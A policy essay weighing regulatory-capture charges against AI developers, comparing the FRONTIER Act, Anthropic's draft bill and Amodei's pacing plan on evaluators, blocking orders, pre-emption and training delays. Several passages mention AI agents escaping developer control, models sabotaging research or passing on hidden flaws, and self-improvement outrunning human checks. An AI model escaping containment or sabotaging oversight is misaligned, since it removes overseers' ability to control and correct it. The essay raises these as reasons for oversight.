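Marc Andreessen made the charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), borrowing Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. He cast the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who runs a fund for AI start-ups, said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. He called mandatory licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea".

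Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. He wrote that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

The argument is that large developers exaggerate a danger, frightened voters demand action, and the government then requires developers to get its permission before releasing a model. Large companies can pay for the lawyers and tests and can wait for approval, but start-ups can't. Open-source developers are in the worst position, because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. This last point is strong even if nobody is exaggerating.

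Supporters of licensing have three replies. The first is that the cost is small compared with the developers' budgets. The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed evaluator only for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. If evaluation cost such a developer $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would add at most about 0.6% to its average yearly AI spending. This argument covers fees but not delays, which could cost far more.

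The second reply is that thresholds exempt small firms. Critics can answer that a later Congress may lower the thresholds, and that fixed thresholds cover more firms as computing gets cheaper.

Third, many supporters gain nothing from the rules. The researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both backed SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill of 2024, although neither ran a company that the bill would have protected. Reece (2026) quotes an open letter in which staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies argue that society "may need the option to buy time". Yandle's theory also predicts sincere supporters, so their existence doesn't rule out self-interest among the companies, but it does show that some people support the rules for reasons other than profit.

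### What the companies lobbied for

If the capture argument is right, leading developers will ask for strict rules with low thresholds, and will still want them when a real bill arrives. If the companies mean what they say about danger, they should support binding limits on themselves, in private as well as in public. If they simply dislike costs, they would praise regulation in general, oppose particular bills, and prefer one light national rule to several state ones.

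OpenAI's record mostly fits the third prediction. A month after Altman's testimony, Time reported that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 for lighter treatment of general-purpose models. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although it covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train and so placed no comparable duty on most start-ups. In 2025 OpenAI asked for relief from state laws.

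Large developers' opposition to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the capture argument, but a company that wanted a barrier to entry might also have opposed the bill, because a rule that binds only the largest companies gives them no advantage over entrants. The better test is whether any large developer asked lawmakers to cover more small firms, and there is little sign that any did before 2026.

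Anthropic's record is mixed, and its own bill is the hardest part to explain. It asked California to remove the parts of SB 1047 that let the state act before any harm occurred, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It later supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### Two bills and a plan

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and described it as a version of proposals the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Six weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a more ambitious law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside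 the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and slower frontier development overall.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for larger companies | Above 10^25 FLOP | Those of frontier AI companies |
| **Outside evaluation** | Evaluators need a Commerce Department licence | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves | Outside testing, plus evaluators inside the companies |
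| **Power to block** | The Commerce Secretary can stop training, release or internal use | A federal court can stop release or use if Commerce asks | The government can block risky training |
| **State laws** | Overrides those on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides the same kinds, and state orders to suspend a model for catastrophic risk | Not among the five principles |
| **Wait before a new model helps build the next** | None | None | Perhaps 60 to 90 days |

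### Who licenses and pays the evaluators

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed evaluator. At least every six months, the evaluator reports to Commerce and the company on whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including safeguards for models the company uses only internally.

The evaluator has a legal right of access to the company's records, staff and systems, and must disclose any limit on that access. The company can redact the public version, but Commerce can see the whole report and review redactions that look too broad. This would fix much of what went wrong in the METR review that Anthropic heavily redacted.

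Anthropic's draft is much looser. Evaluators would not need a licence, and Commerce could not set standards for them. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The pollution experiment in Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors, supports this prediction.

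The draft also falls short of what Amodei asked for in June, which was either a government agency or private evaluators "authorized and inspected" by the government. Yandle would look for a commercial interest behind a detail like this.

The FRONTIER Act has a milder form of the same weakness, since the developer still chooses its evaluator. Commerce must write rules on conflicts of interest, and it can revoke a licence if models that an evaluator approved prove inadequately protected. But the first clear proof of failure may be a catastrophe, so an evaluator could be lenient for years without being caught. Evaluators also have less reason to be careful because the Act protects them from lawsuits unless a victim proves wilful misconduct.

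The standard is vague. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but there is no agreed way to calculate either. The Act sets fines for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but no specific fine for rejecting the evaluator's advice. Commerce would have to specify in its regulations when a fix is compulsory.

King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, sees the flexibility as a strength because evaluators can update their methods faster than Congress can amend a law. That is a good argument for leaving test methods out of the statute, but it doesn't justify letting companies choose their own evaluators. Commerce could assign evaluators and pay them from fees on the largest developers.

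Licensing would also create a new group with money at stake. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market for verifiers. Those verifiers would have a reason to lobby for more audits whether or not audits work. The Act sensibly asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on evaluators' independence and on barriers to entry.

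The *embedded evaluators* Amodei proposes, outsiders with access like an employee's, could add more than either bill's periodic reports. They could see how a company behaves between audits and would not have to rely on a document it had prepared. Anthropic has already begun working with some, which gives it a head start over rivals that have not. Hosting them would be easy for a company with thousands of staff but hard for one with fifty, so only the largest developers should have to do it.

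### Who can block a model, and on what showing

Both bills set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, figures taken from California law. Anthropic's draft covers only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

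The word *imminent* matters more than the numbers. If an evaluator finds that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus and that its safeguards are easy to defeat, the danger is real. But nobody can say who will misuse the model or when, so a court applying Anthropic's draft might not call the harm imminent. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so Commerce could argue that the *risk* already exists even if no attack is near.

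The bills also differ on who has to persuade whom. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order before justifying it. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step in an emergency. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after a new finding. Courts can review the case before a final order only on constitutional grounds. They can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

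Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce must petition a federal court to block a model, and the court decides "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court must consider the harm that blocking would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

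Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a public post, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. He defended a meaningful legal standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the process to urgent cases of workplace or chemical danger, and said that the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. If so, the government could still do to another model what it did to Fable 5, and the draft would protect the company less than it seems to.

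Mowshowitz replies that officials in workplace cases can get a temporary order without warning the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He accepts that the government might abuse the power but thinks a formal process would be better than the improvised one it used on Fable 5.

The dispute is partly about whether it is worse to stop a safe model or to leave a dangerous one running. A federal judge found that the government that would hold this power had retaliated against Anthropic, so the company's fear is reasonable. But a slow procedure could leave a dangerous model running during litigation. The two bills could be combined so that Commerce could stop a model at once for two weeks, then would have to persuade a court to extend the order. The court should weigh the harm from both errors.

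The FRONTIER Act tries to limit improvised action by making these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still be able to use other laws if it gave another reason, such as espionage. Officials can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so an order restricting one has to come before release.

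### Overriding state laws

Pre-emption should be judged against the state laws it removes. The FRONTIER Act overrides state rules on outside audits, incident reports, and disclosure of catastrophic risks. States keep their general laws and their rules on children, the use of AI, and their own purchases.

The federal replacement is stronger than California's SB 53 in several ways. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Losing control of a model would count as an incident however little harm it caused, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape of its agents in the summer of 2026, which California officials said fell below their threshold. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce the federal duties, which would help if an administration lost interest in enforcing them.

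The bill's timing is flawed. It does not delay pre-emption, but it would give large developers up to a year after it passed to publish their federal safety frameworks and arrange their first audits. If "new substantive obligations" includes the duties in existing state laws, as Hashim assumes, states could lose their rules months before the federal ones began. Congress could fix this by overriding each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

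The June draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Mollenkamp. The July bill covers a narrower list of subjects but has no expiry date. A single national rule helps every developer, including start-ups that can't follow several state laws at once, but it also stops states from adding protections if Congress fails to update the rule.

Anthropic's draft takes more power from the states and gives less in return, because Commerce could not strengthen the federal standards later. Cimino wrote that pre-emption should come only with a very strong federal standard, and that Anthropic would revise the wording. He said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut a model down. He added that some members of Congress won't support a bill unless it limits state regulation. Any federal law may therefore need some pre-emption,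 but that doesn't explain why Anthropic's opening proposal favored the company so heavily.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

The most original part of Amodei's November plan is a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. The wait addresses *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model speeds up work on the next until people can no longer check what is happening. The concern is practical because AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies.

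A wait would give evaluators time to find hidden flaws before a model could pass them on or sabotage research, and would give the company time to improve its monitoring. The benefit depends on what people do with that time, and if nobody tests the model, the wait only postpones the problem.

The duty is also hard to define. A company could release several slightly better models, none of them "much stronger" than the last. Officials would need to decide whether fixing a bug in training software counts as helping to build a model. Only somebody inside the company could check compliance, so the wait would work only with embedded evaluators.

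The rule would also leave a gap if it covered only a company's use of its own models. A rival that bought access to a new model on its release could use it for research immediately, while the developer had to wait. To close the gap, the rule would have to cover anyone who trains frontier models.

### A verdict on each provision

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are legislators, so the table counts the benefit to the companies and groups that support each idea.

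| Provision | Safety value | Burden on rivals | Who benefits commercially | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Licensed evaluators** (FRONTIER) | Fairly high, because of access to internal evidence | Low, since only the largest companies need one | Evaluation firms | **Amend:** let Commerce assign and pay them |
| **Self-certified evaluators** (draft) | Low | Low for giants, higher just above the compute threshold | Anthropic, which gets lighter checks | **Replace** with licensed evaluators |
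| **Embedded evaluators** (plan) | Potentially high, but untested | High for small companies | Anthropic, which has started already | **Accept** for the largest developers |
| **72-hour incident reports** (FRONTIER) | Moderate, since officials can warn others | Low | Hardly anyone | **Accept** |
| **Blocking by official order** (FRONTIER) | High if officials use it honestly | High for a company with one product | Whichever companies officials favour | **Amend:** earlier review by a court |
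| **Blocking only by a court** (draft) | Lower, because it is slow and needs strong proof | Low | Any developer with a risky model | **Amend:** allow a short pause first |
| **Pre-emption** (both bills) | Depends on the federal rule; negative if that rule is weak | Lower than under many state laws | All developers | **Amend:** start with the federal duties |
| **60 to 90 day wait** (plan) | Possibly high, but hard to enforce | Depends on whether it binds companies that are catching up | Leaders, if it binds everyone | **Amend:** define the trigger and test it first |

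### Opposite complaints about one draft

Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft was too weak on Anthropic, while Sacks thought it would cover most of Silicon Valley. These complaints are compatible because they concern different provisions. The safety advocates mainly objected to the evaluators and the blocking power, and Sacks objected to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

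Both complaints can be right. A start-up just above the threshold would have to pay for an evaluation, while the power to block, the hardest provision to use, would mainly affect companies with the most powerful models. A critic of capture would expect that pattern. But self-certification, the weakness that helps Anthropic, might also make the evaluation cheap for the start-up.

Anthropic may have had another motive. Hashim thinks it wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. That would explain the demanding test for blocking, and perhaps the ban on suspensions by other agencies. It doesn't explain why evaluators could certify themselves, since a stricter licence for evaluators would give a hostile president little extra power over Anthropic. Commercial convenience or haste explains that better.

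The draft did more than serve industry. Hashim credits it with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates research. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry complained about the audits in the June draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours. The FRONTIER Act also had critics.

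The FRONTIER Act may have the same fault Sacks found in Anthropic's draft. The Act counts the computing power used in the original training run as well as in any later changes. It is unclear whether a start-up that adapts an open model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP becomes a "frontier developer". If it does, the start-up would have to publish a report on its model and report incidents, though it would not need an evaluator.

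The Act's heavier duties also miss some big spenders, because they apply only to companies with both high spending and high revenue. A company with no revenue could spend $20 billion on AI and still avoid them. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which protects new entrants but leaves out a small, efficient model that turns out to be dangerous.

In December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for Anthropic's approach in legislative language. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he described the resulting draft as short of a formal bill, acknowledged mistakes, and said that he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond its task. His account makes the draft weaker evidence of what he personally wanted, but it is still good evidence of what his company showed legislators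 when it expected few people to see it.

The charge of capture remains unproven by Carpenter and Moss's standard because no law has changed. If Congress passed the self-certification clause, investigators would have an unusually clear record of where it came from.

### Whether a costly delay shows sincerity

In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 staff moved to safety work. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and voluntarily began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

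The delay is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have been less likely than a sincere one to choose it. The evidence is stronger when the delay causes the company a large loss that is hard to reverse and that outsiders can verify.

The cost of the delay to Anthropic is uncertain. The company kept selling its existing models and continued smaller-scale research. Reuters reported that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so investors evidently did not think the announcement as a whole was bad for the company. The delay may still have cost it money. The same announcement included a plan for laws that investors may have expected to help Anthropic, and one morning's trading is a noisy measure.

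The benefit to everyone else is easier to doubt. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, roughly 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The figure comes from a model of AI progress and could be well off, but it is plausible that one company's pause does little while its rivals continue.

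This estimate measures the safety value of the delay, not the size of Anthropic's sacrifice. A company can make a real sacrifice that achieves almost nothing, so the small number is not evidence that Amodei is insincere. It supports his claim that slowing down requires rules for the whole industry, and it means the delay is no substitute for those rules.

The voluntary wait is also much shorter, at 14 days, than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. A company that feared losing its position would accept a longer wait only if its rivals had to as well. The difference is consistent with sincerity, but also with wanting a rule that burdens competitors as much as it burdens Anthropic.

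A better test is whether Anthropic supports provisions that would hurt it, even when few people are watching. The October draft counts against the company because it was confidential and lenient towards developers, while the new plan's power to block training counts in its favour. The next text it sends to Congress should be more informative than either. Support for licensed evaluators whom Anthropic doesn't choose would be stronger evidence in its favour.

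Even a clear answer would settle little about the policy, because a sincere chief executive could still propose a wait that nobody can enforce.

### Could a coordinated slowdown be a cartel?

In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, while Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Competition law normally forbids leading rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

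In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled without admitting it. The alleged agreement would have spared each company the risk that a rival would install the equipment first. AI companies could save far more from a similar agreement to slow down, because they would spend less on chips and training while customers kept paying for existing models.

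A good purpose does not necessarily make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful.

Companies may, however, jointly ask the government for a rule. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled that they may, in a case about railways that had campaigned against a law that would have allowed heavier trucks. If Congress then sets the pace, the companies are obeying a law instead of a private agreement. In his September plan, Amodei asked governments and industry to govern the pace together. This is legally safer than a private agreement but leaves open how much the companies would decide. Companies could also ask the Justice Department in advance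 whether it would challenge a particular agreement.

The economic effect depends on which companies the slowdown applies to. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a smaller rival, and a 90-day wait delays each new generation of models by the full 90 days. If the wait applies only to the leader, its advantage falls to about three months after one generation and disappears after two. If it applies to both, the rival stays six months behind. A cartel usually breaks down when outsiders can expand, so leaders who wanted one would try to extend the wait to everyone.

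Safety can justify some extension, because a follower that catches up will soon have the same dangerous model. The wait could therefore start at a fixed level of capability, set where models become dangerous. Companies well below that level could move as fast as they liked and narrow the gap, but no company could rush past it.

Amodei also wants the United States to keep its controls on exports of AI chips to China while seeking cooperation on safety. His reason is that Chinese developers could otherwise use an American slowdown to catch up. The controls also hold back the foreign developers most able to undercut American companies. Because they have both effects, the controls need to be assessed separately from the slowdown.

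Regulators could reduce the risk of a cartel by setting the waiting period themselves and forbidding the companies to discuss prices, customers or release dates with each other. The power to slow development could also expire unless Congress renewed it. If the companies then fought to make smaller developers wait at lower levels of capability, or raised prices together during the slowdown, the cartel explanation would be much more convincing.
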